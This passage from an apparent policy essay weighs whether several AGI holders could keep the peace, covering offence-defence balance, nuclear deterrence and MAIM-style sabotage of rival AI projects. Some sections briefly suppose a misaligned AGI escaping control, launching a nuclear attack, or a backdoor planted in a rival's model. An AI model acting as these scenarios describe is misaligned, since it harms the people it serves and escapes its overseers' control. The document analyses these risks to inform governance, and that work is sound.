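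This is evidence against Herd's assumption that more powerful AI on all sides favours whoever attacks, but it doesn't refute Tyre. The models describe more effort in a kind of conflict that already exists, while Tyre worries about kinds that nobody has seen. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves list new forms of conflict as a separate way technology can change the balance. The models also measure how much gets through, and a single success might be enough for a catastrophic attack. In the software example, when each side has found nine of the ten flaws, the attacker still has an average of 0.9 flaws that the defender hasn't found.

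Defenders can also find a flaw and fail to close it in time, as happened with the Firefox flaws that GLM-5.3 exploited. In the zero-day model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender discovers it, so the model overestimates how well defenders do. But it may also underestimate them, because it treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated. If AI tools tend to find the same flaws, attackers would have fewer that only they know about.

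Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish the advantage of striking first from the offence-defence balance. Two armies might find it very hard to take ground from each other but very easy to destroy each other's aircraft before take-off. Each would then be tempted to strike first even though conquest was difficult. Cheap defences don't remove the danger Herd describes if a surprise attack could destroy whatever a holder would use to hit back.

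A greater offensive advantage can sometimes mean less suffering. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large armies and fight large wars. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and smaller. This difference matters little if even a short war would kill hundreds of millions of people.

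### Preparing an attack in secret

In Herd's scenario, a holder planning to attack first gets well ahead of its rivals without their noticing. The size of the lead it needs depends on whether Tyre's conditions hold. If they don't, he writes, many roughly aligned AIs could together defeat even the strongest one, provided its lead was small and the AIs didn't collude. By Epoch AI's count, the typical leading model since GPT-4 has stayed on top for about seven weeks, though one company's lead can last for months. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, similarly argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. But these defences would protect people only if they were installed before the attack.

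Herd answers that a hidden AGI could build up its strength out of sight, underground or far from Earth if necessary. Such a project would have to start small. If it began with a millionth of the world's industrial capacity, it would need 20 doublings to match what the world has now. At one doubling a year, this would take 20 years, in which inspectors or spies would have many chances to find it. At one doubling a month, it would take 20 months. If everyone else's industry doubled just as fast, the hidden project would never catch up. So besides staying hidden, the attacker has to either grow faster than its rivals, perhaps because they are unwilling to expand as ruthlessly, or find a weapon that needs little industry.

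How easy it is to hide a bid for power also depends on who holds the AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that a government has far more force than a company and can monitor it and take control of it. A government's own project has no such overseer. Companies might therefore be less likely than states to launch a secret bid for power, as long as their governments are watching and understand what they see.

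Herd mentions that several loosely cooperating AGI holders could stop both secret preparations and the spread of AGI by keeping the whole world under surveillance. He hopes that encryption could preserve people's privacy but doesn't know whether this is possible. Defenders that respect such limits would be at some disadvantage. As *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* notes, a defensive AI has to obey the law, while an attacker can break into any server and spend stolen money. But a lawful defender can count on public trust and the cooperation of the authorities.

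### Attackers that do not need to win

Tyre's conditions are about winning a war. An attacker that doesn't care whether it survives has an easier task. Steven Byrnes considers such a case in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* Its focus, as Herd summarises it, is misaligned AGI that launches an all-out attack soon after it appears, before people have strengthened their societies and computer networks against it. The main danger is that the AGI sets off a full nuclear exchange.

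This attacker wouldn't need factories, a new weapon or a long secret build-up, because the means of destruction already exist. A defence against it would have to be in place early and protect nuclear forces from being tricked or provoked into war.

Herd finds this scenario less likely than his own. He expects AGI to mostly follow instructions and the first groups that control it to avoid apocalyptic attacks. The scenario also begins with an AGI that nobody controls, so it supports the claim that AGI is dangerous more than the claim that several obedient AGIs are dangerous. But if AGI spreads to an owner who is willing to die, an obedient AGI would do on that owner's orders what Byrnes fears from a disobedient one.

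### Why owners who want peace might fail to keep it

War destroys things that both sides want, so rivals usually have some settlement available that would leave both better off. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, adapts an explanation of war by James Fearon to show why even perfectly rational agents might miss it:

- They hide information. A country that overestimates its strength, or underestimates its rival's will to fight, may attack because it expects an easy victory.
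- They can't bind themselves. A country whose rival will soon be much stronger may attack now, because the rival has no way to guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later.
- They make incompatible commitments. Each side vows to accept nothing less than a certain share, expecting the other to give way, and the shares add up to more than there is.

The inability to make binding promises is an especially serious problem with AGI, because power could shift so quickly. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* makes this argument about conflict between AIs and people. AI capabilities grow steadily with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, so a bargain that suits both sides today may not suit whichever side is stronger next year. The same would be true of two governments whose AGIs improve at different rates.

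AGI might also make promises easier to trust. Clifton suggests that AGIs could let rivals inspect copies of them, or two AGIs could jointly build a successor designed to carry out their treaty. The copies could report back only what the bargain requires, so neither side has to reveal its weaknesses. If the AGIs obey their owners, the owners would have to permit these arrangements.

Clifton thinks these remedies may arrive too late. Early AGI may be able to start a destructive war before it can inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. Even if it can do both, a holder may skip the work for fear of falling behind. Partial progress could also make matters worse, because the ability to make credible promises also makes threats more credible. None of these tools fully removes the risk of incompatible commitments. A companion post, also from the Center on Long-Term Risk, *When is intent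 alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), therefore argues that intent alignment is not enough to prevent wars that nobody would endorse.

Another reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is more hopeful, because every holder would have superhuman advice. An AGI that foresaw disaster would presumably warn its owner and suggest a cooperative alternative. This seems right if such an alternative exists and each side can check that the other is following it, but good advice may not help if they can't check. In the two-holder illustration, a holder that puts the chance of an imminent attack at 10 per cent does best to strike first, so a clever adviser would recommend striking.

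Leaders' temptation to strike depends on what they believe, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, warns that fear of a disarming AGI attack could provoke a preventive one even if no AGI could carry out the disarming attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of research on the same question, finds that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong. Uncertainty could also make leaders reluctant to take great risks while they can't tell how large or close the danger is. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

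### The arithmetic of many holders

Even if each holder is very unlikely to start a catastrophe, many holders over a long time can make one likely. People on both sides of the debate recognise the danger of AGI spreading to more holders. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which favours having several AI powers, lists it among the risks. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

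Suppose that each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. Nine holders then get through 50 years with a probability of

0.999^(9 × 50) ≈ 64 per cent

With a hundred holders, the probability is

0.999^(100 × 50) ≈ 0.7 per cent

No holder has become more reckless. There are simply 5,000 chances for something to go wrong instead of 450.

The weakest assumption is that the risk from each holder is independent of the others. Herd remarks that the world has survived nuclear weapons with only nine countries holding them, which suggests that more would be worse. A reader replied that deterrence might grow with numbers, because an aggressor would have everyone else to fear. If an attacker had a separate 90 per cent chance of defeating each of eight rivals, its chance of defeating them all would be only 43 per cent. But if a single breakthrough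 worked against everyone at once, the extra rivals would hardly lower the attacker's chances. For a hundred holders to be as safe as nine, deterrence would have to cut the risk from each one to about an eleventh of what it is with nine. It would also have to work on small groups and individuals, who may have no territory to retaliate against.

The risk can also change over time. Suppose that the total risk from all holders is 5 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that. The chance of never having a catastrophe is then

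0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 90 per cent

This holds however long the world lasts, because nearly all the danger falls in the first few years and the yearly risks add up to only 10 per cent.

Catastrophe becomes certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up to an unlimited total. Any constant risk does this, however small, and so do some falling risks. If the risk is 5 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the total grows without limit and the chance of lasting forever is zero. Yet the world would have a 77 per cent chance of getting through the first century and about a 49 per cent chance of getting through a million years, so the eventual certainty of catastrophe would give nobody much reason to hurry.

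Anyone who claims that a multipolar world must eventually end in catastrophe therefore has to show that the risk won't fall fast enough. One reason to expect this, according to Herd and Tyre, is that AGI keeps spreading and new technology keeps creating new ways to attack. If the number of holders doubles every year, the risk from each one has to fall to a quarter of its previous level each year for the total to halve. Better defences and inspections might reduce the risk that quickly among a few governments that watch each other closely, but they are unlikely to do so among a growing number of holders. Rivals may try to keep the number small because of this danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could give the players reason to cooperate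 on stopping the spread.

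## What kept nuclear rivals from war, and what carries over to AI

Nuclear weapons are the nearest historical case of rivals holding the means to destroy one another. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly in August 1949, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from this history. People draw opposite lessons from the history because they disagree about why the peace lasted and how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons.

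### How nuclear deterrence works

Before 1945 a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons mattered mainly because they removed this step. A nuclear-armed country that is losing on the battlefield can still destroy the winner's cities.

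Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak country that cares more can outbid a strong one. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, add in the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* that North Korea resists coercion even though the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times its economic strength.

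Six conditions have helped to keep this kind of deterrence stable:

- Some of each side's weapons can survive a surprise attack. The United States has kept nuclear missiles hidden at sea in submarines since 1960.
- Each side can see roughly what the other has. Satellites can count missile silos and bombers, and they ended the American fear of a missile gap in 1961.
- The victim of an attack would know whom to punish, because satellites and radar can trace a missile to its launch site.
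- Few countries have the weapons.
- The material is hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Producing either takes large and unusual plants.
- Rivals have agreed on limits. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers and strictly limited missile defences, which deliberately left each of them open to retaliation.

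Survivable weapons make several of the other conditions easier to meet. A state that can always retaliate has less to fear from a rival that hides a few extra missiles, so it can sign a treaty without perfect inspections. It can also wait before responding when its warning system signals an attack.

### How much of the peace was luck

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) count the absence of total war between the superpowers among the great successes of the twentieth century and credit deterrence with a central role. Deterrence hasn't stopped all fighting between nuclear powers. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, although they kept the war limited. On at least two other occasions, the nuclear peace may have depended on the judgement of one or two people.

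On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm the captain. Other veterans of the mission have doubted parts of this story.

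Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

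Neither incident shows that the world was one decision away from nuclear war. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might have had the same doubts. The number of such incidents matters less than how dangerous each one was, which nobody knows. If the Cold War had ten and each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, the world had a 90 per cent chance of getting through them all, but only an 11 per cent chance if the risk was 20 per cent each time.

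The length of the peace doesn't settle the question either. The 77 years from the first Soviet test to 2026 make a high yearly risk hard to believe, but they are compatible with a wide range of lower ones:

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |

The record is not enough to show with any confidence whether the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent. At the higher figure, a nuclear war in the next century would be more than six times as likely.

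Deterrence may also get credit for a peace that had other causes. Both superpowers had just been through the Second World War, and neither wanted the other's territory. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) claims only that the bomb has "plausibly" limited the risk of another world war. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, published in Russian by Minval Politika as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, warns that people who cite nuclear governance as a model for AI credit it with disputed successes.

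Still, the conditions probably made a lucky outcome more likely. Petrov could treat the alarm as false partly because five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. If five had been enough, waiting for radar confirmation would have been much riskier.

### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive AGI

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a war between them over AGI would be a war between nuclear powers. An attacker could escape retaliation only by destroying all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or by having a nearly perfect defence against any that survived. Fearon argues that neither is likely, even with superintelligence.

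A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of sinking each of ten submarines would sink all ten only about 60 per cent of the time, and a single survivor could carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. A new kind of sensor might reveal all the submarines at once, but the attack would then depend entirely on a sensor that nobody has tested in a nuclear war. Fearon stresses this problem because a disarming strike has thousands of uncertain steps and no state can rehearse it. An AGI could run simulations, but its owner would struggle to tell whether they were accurate.

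The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. Fearon mentions decoys, better-isolated command systems and paper tables of random codes. If AGI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them. A cyberattack on command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

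Fearon thinks missile defence is even harder. An attacker can surround its missiles with decoys and make them change course unpredictably. It could also smuggle small bombs into enemy cities in advance. Smugglers already bring in huge quantities of drugs, and in 2025 Ukraine hid drones deep inside Russia before using them against Russian airfields. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

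Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, is much less confident that weapons can stay hidden. He argues that AI can combine data from phones, cameras, drones and satellites to find targets that survive by moving, including submarines and many missiles. His example is an app that an American car insurer gives customers a discount for installing. It records how fast they accelerate, where they go and how their driving changes after an hour in a pub, and it can show whether a parent or a teenager is driving.

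The example shows what AI can do with plenty of data, but the driver has agreed to carry the tracker, while a navy works hard to keep its submarines from giving off any signal. Radio waves and light also don't travel far through seawater. Bracken's case is stronger for mobile launchers and political leaders, because they move on land among phones and cameras. He also writes that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find a counter.

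How long an advantage lasts could be decisive. In an interview with Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and Lalwani said that AI could plausibly improve targeting but that physics and countermeasures would limit the gain. Yet they warn of "windows of vulnerability" if AI improves faster than states can adapt. New submarines take years to build, but so does a worldwide network of sensors, which gives the defender some time. Software can change in days, so command systems may be exposed sooner than submarines. Winter-Levy and Lalwani want governments to search their nuclear systems now for weaknesses that AI could exploit.

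Fearon accepts that AGI might temporarily make a first strike somewhat more promising. He doubts that a leader would launch one in calm conditions and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. A threatened state's efforts to restore its deterrent could also be dangerous. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly predicts that governments won't hand launch decisions to machines, but that arms racing and miscalculation will make nuclear war more likely.

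If Fearon is right, one AI power couldn't safely conquer another that had well-protected nuclear weapons, even if the attacker's AI were far better. This seriously weakens the argument that a holder of AGI must strike first or lose everything. It is much less reassuring for AI powers without nuclear weapons, including every company. The threat of nuclear retaliation also wouldn't deter an attacker that is willing to die. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves.

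### Which conditions AGI would meet

Nuclear weapons might continue to deter invasion while AGI creates dangers they don't deter. Whether AI powers could also restrain one another's use of AGI depends partly on how many of the six conditions AGI meets.

An AGI is easier to preserve through an attack than a missile is, because its owner can store copies of the model in many places and restore it from any one of them. But a stored copy can't retaliate without chips and electricity, and a physical counterattack also requires machines. An enemy that destroyed a country's largest data centres might leave the AGI intact but the country unable to run it at scale. States could respond by spreading out their computing power, as they did with their missiles, though this would make it less efficient.

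Visibility is a larger problem. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are computing. In his paper for Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage doubts that outward signs alone could distinguish civilian from military computing. Rivals could therefore find it very hard to judge how far ahead anyone was, as they did in the missile race of the 1950s.

Attackers would also be harder to identify. Karl Mueller points out that everyone would notice a large missile strike, but a state might be able to hide its part in a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination. Threats of retaliation are much less likely to deter someone who expects to stay anonymous. If a released virus killed millions of people, investigators might never learn whether a government, a small group or a laboratory accident was responsible.

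Nuclear weapons have spread to nine countries in about 80 years, while AI development already involves tens of firms and countries, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) observes. A thief can also steal a finished model by copying a file, whereas a spy who learns how to build a bomb still needs the plutonium. Copying makes disarmament harder too. After South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs, IAEA inspectors could check its uranium against its production records. A developer that deleted a dangerous model would have no comparable way to prove that it hadn't kept a copy.

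Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to bomb material. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* proposes treating them more like uranium, with stricter export controls and monitoring. Brundage considers monitoring feasible for leading models but not for the many smaller ones. He reasons that a chip can perform only so many computations per second, and that the few firms that make the best chips could help governments track them. Inspectors could then ask each country to account for how its chips had been used, until little computing power remained unexplained.

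Chips are still a weaker bottleneck than plutonium. Physics largely fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI. Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training it. The scarcity of fissile material has helped limit nuclear weapons to nine countries. Chip controls could delay the spread of AGI, perhaps by years, but they couldn't keep the number of holders that low.

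Both problems make arms control harder, because a treaty needs something inspectors can see and count. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical and it is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors would have to look so deeply into both that a government might fear the inspection more than a rival's cheating.

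### Where AI differs from a weapon

Unlike a nuclear weapon, which can benefit a country without ever being launched, AI is worth very little unless it is used. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear model mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Governments can't adopt a simple taboo against using something that their hospitals, banks and armies rely on every day. They would have to forbid particular uses, which are easier to hide and to argue about. But AI's peacetime value also gives rivals more to lose from a war and more to offer one another in a bargain.

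Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, which changes who makes the dangerous decisions. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear analogy is misdirecting AI policy, and that writers on the subject have neglected three parts of the analogy: command and control, safety, and the habit of describing AI as a new Manhattan Project. She gives two examples of that habit: an American commission that recommended a Manhattan-style programme for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the present race "Manhattan Project 2".

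On command and control, Gibbons compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who can decide to release a powerful model. She finds the analogy useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. But the harm from releasing a model comes about in a way that has no close parallel in nuclear history. A president who orders a launch knows what will follow within the hour, while a company head releases a product that millions of people can use, a few of whom may use it to develop biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

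Gibbons's comparison shows a weakness in any plan to deter AI catastrophes the way states deter nuclear attacks. Deterrence works by threatening the person who decides to attack. For a nuclear attack, that person is usually a head of government, who has a country to lose. But the attacker may be an unknown user if an AI model is widely available, and threatening the developer's home country would do little to restrain that user. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

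The danger may also come from the AI itself. A warhead has no aims, so for 80 years strategists could focus on the people who controlled it. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) includes the possibility that weak oversight of powerful AI leads to a loss of control and the systems themselves become a threat. Retaliating against a rival government wouldn't help then, because that government might be a victim too. This difference weakens the analogy with nuclear weapons only if some AI systems disobey their owners.

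### Chicken, scorpions and the "suicide region"

On a hopeful reading of nuclear history, enemies with every reason to distrust each other learned to live with weapons that could have destroyed them both. Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, wants to apply the same lessons to AI and keep humans accountable for it. Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, is more worried. He starts from Robert Oppenheimer's comparison of the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. Rivals in that position can reach a stable truce, as players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma can, but Kluth doubts that anything about AI is stable enough for one.

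He prefers an image of Schelling's, in which two enemies stand in a room full of gasoline, holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to burn the room down on purpose, but each can act more and more recklessly to make the other give in for fear of an accident. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

The game of chicken offers more hope than the prisoner's dilemma. Losing is better than crashing, so a driver who is sure that the other won't swerve does best to swerve. Crashes happen when each driver expects the other to give way, or when one loses control of the car.

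*The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, denies that rivals in an AGI race would back down. It argues that the first country to get AGI would gain so much that its rival could never recover. This would put both in a "suicide region", where each knows the technology is unsafe but fears losing the race more. They would share the risk of extinction, but only one could win, so each would accept the risk and keep going. In the essay's view, the last arms race was survivable because nuclear technology made war irrational, and AGI provides no such restraint.

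This reasoning depends on how bad it would be to lose. Suppose two equal states race, with a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroys both. Each values winning at 1, catastrophe at 0 and a safe victory by its rival at *d*. A state that keeps racing can expect

0.5 × (1 + *d*)/2

If it stops and the risk stays at 50 per cent, it gets 0.5 × *d*, which is lower for any *d* below 1. So it races, as the Lowy Institute essay predicts. But a rival with nobody chasing it could take more care. If that lowered the risk to 20 per cent, stopping would be worth 0.8 × *d*, and a state would do better to stop whenever *d* was above about 0.45.

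A state therefore stays in the suicide region when it believes that defeat is nearly as bad as extinction and that its own restraint would not make the race much safer. Fearon's argument challenges the first belief. If nuclear weapons still protect the loser from conquest, coming second might mean a smaller economy and less influence, but the country would survive. The Lowy essay's argument depends on AGI overcoming nuclear deterrents or making them irrelevant.

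Kluth also describes a better game, the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the other gets nothing. Neither has a reason to leave as long as each trusts the other to stay. The stag stands for AI's potential benefits, such as cures for diseases, and Kluth thinks the United States and China could pursue them together if they slowed down and checked on each other. He admits that these games assume human players. An AI that acts on its own may not share the human instinct to avoid disaster, and it could start one without any human deciding to, then build more AIs that could do the same.

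### What the nuclear record can prove

The United States and the Soviet Union could have destroyed each other for decades, yet the Cold War ended without a nuclear war. Hostile states with that power are therefore not bound to use it within a few decades. Anyone who thinks that rivalry between several AI powers must end in catastrophe needs a reason specific to AI, such as how easily AI systems can be copied or how hard it is to identify an attacker.

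The record of nuclear rivals avoiding war can't show that a world with several AI powers would probably be safe. It is a single history, the yearly risk of nuclear war is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and few of the conditions that made nuclear deterrence stable would hold for AGI. The record also can't rule out an eventual catastrophe from nuclear weapons alone.

But a missing condition doesn't prove that catastrophe will follow. The superpowers avoided nuclear war even though they lacked several of the conditions for years. The first Soviet nuclear test came 11 years before the first American submarine armed with nuclear missiles went on patrol, 14 years before Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, and 23 years before they agreed to limit their missiles. They may have been lucky, or rivals may need less to keep the peace than strategists think.

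The superpowers had time to learn, which AI powers may not have. A surprise attack with the few bombs that existed in 1949 couldn't have destroyed either country outright, and the arsenals took years to grow. If AGI arrives slowly, rivals could build protections after seeing the danger, as the superpowers did. If it becomes powerful within months, they would need ways to inspect computing power, trace attacks and talk in a crisis already in place before anyone has AGI.

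## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, expect that if one state came close to having the only superintelligence, its rivals would threaten to disable its project. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, the sabotage would come before the superintelligence was finished.

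Rivals would have two reasons to stop such a project. If it succeeded, its owner could develop weapons much faster than anyone else and might even overcome nuclear deterrents. No promise to use that power peacefully would reassure the others. If it failed, the AI could escape control and threaten everyone, including the owner's allies.

*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, ranks the possible attacks by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks on training runs, followed by hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinating leading researchers and firing missiles at data centres. The most severe are nuclear attacks, including explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States. A state could start with the mildest attacks and give its rival a chance to back down before each further step.

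States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. But Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea had few, so these cases are weak evidence about what would happen if the United States and China sabotaged each other.

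*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts this kind of deterrence. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that states tell each other which projects they consider intolerable, agree on inspections and avoid making their own data centres too hard to attack. The threat can keep the peace only if rivals notice a bid for sole control in time, know what would provoke an attack, and can carry out an attack that works without starting a war.

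### Noticing the bid in time

A project to build superintelligence would be hard to hide today. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, that advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground. They also consider security at most AI companies remarkably lax, so a capable intelligence service could learn a great deal.

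It is much harder to tell how dangerous a project is. David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for an international halt to frontier AI development. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis notes that even developers can't predict, for example, how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A model can also become considerably more capable after its main training, through further training or better tools. So a rival government's spy might read every document in the company and still not learn how dangerous the project is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this difficulty its central objection to MAIM.

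Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a threat to punish a violation isn't credible if nobody can detect the violation without the inspections. A state could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI until its rival opened its data centres, but this would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can rely on ordinary espionage at first and add inspections later, which could include checks on where chips are. This seems possible if the two sides have years to build the system, but it is a poor answer if the dangerous project is already under way.

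A government also has to believe what its spies report. Delaney writes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China might follow American progress closely and still fail to see what it means.

### Deciding what would provoke an attack

A red line is an action that a state has said it will respond to. Hendrycks proposes drawing one at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors without human researchers. He expects this process to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

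Companies are likely to approach this line gradually, with each new model taking over a little more of the research, so no single step seems to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already be an early stage. Abecassis also thinks the line is drawn too late. A country whose AIs can do all the research may need only a little longer to turn them into a decisive weapon, so its rivals would have almost no room for error.

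Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. They add that a threat can work without an exact trigger. The United States has never specified how severe a cyberattack would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, and no rival has shut down the American power grid to find out. But everyone would notice if the grid failed. A state that automates its research step by step gives its rivals no such clear event to respond to, so each side could honestly believe it had stayed within the limits.

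As Delaney observes, the case for MAIM is strongest if an intelligence explosion would take months to years. If it took days, rivals would notice too late to respond. If it took decades, they could probably keep up by copying or stealing the leader's models, and would have little reason to attack.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of enough computing power to train the most capable models. Inspectors can see factories and large data centres, and an attacker would have far more time to act. But this line would forbid advanced AI altogether and sacrifice many of its benefits, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* is meant to let safer development continue.

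### Whether sabotage would work

Software is easier to restore than a bombed factory, because a developer that discovers tampering in a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. Abecassis has taken part in war games in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he had yet to see it stop AI development, even with missile strikes.

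Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic because computing power is concentrated in a few places and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Delaney suggests that a state could instead insert hidden malicious code into a rival's model, or merely claim to have done so, and the rival might no longer dare to use the model for military purposes.

Sabotage that only delays a project might still be enough, because the danger comes from the gap between rivals. A defender of the strategy makes this point in a reply under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and counts stealing a model as a way to close the gap. A six-month delay to American projects would nearly remove their average lead of seven months over Chinese ones, but if both sides lost six months, the gap would stay the same.

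A threat that sabotage will *probably* succeed may also fail to deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. It might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 to the state and giving up is worth 0. If sabotage costs it an additional amount *c* and the project has a probability *p* of surviving, trying is worth

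100*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

When *c* is 0, trying is worthwhile however small *p* is. To deter the attempt, *c* has to exceed about 11 if *p* is 10 per cent, and 100 if *p* is 50 per cent. States could therefore rely on sabotage alone only if it almost always worked. Otherwise they would have to threaten further punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Strategists usually consider threats of punishment more likely to escalate than threats to make an action fail.

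Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and it might choose less alarming methods of research. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would know how hostile it was. These are real benefits, but the last one only helps the rivals decide when to start a larger conflict.

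### Whether the target would hit back

A state that attacks a rival's data centre risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance is less dangerous than nuclear war. American leaders might expect this and dismiss a Chinese threat of sabotage as a bluff, especially since China has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

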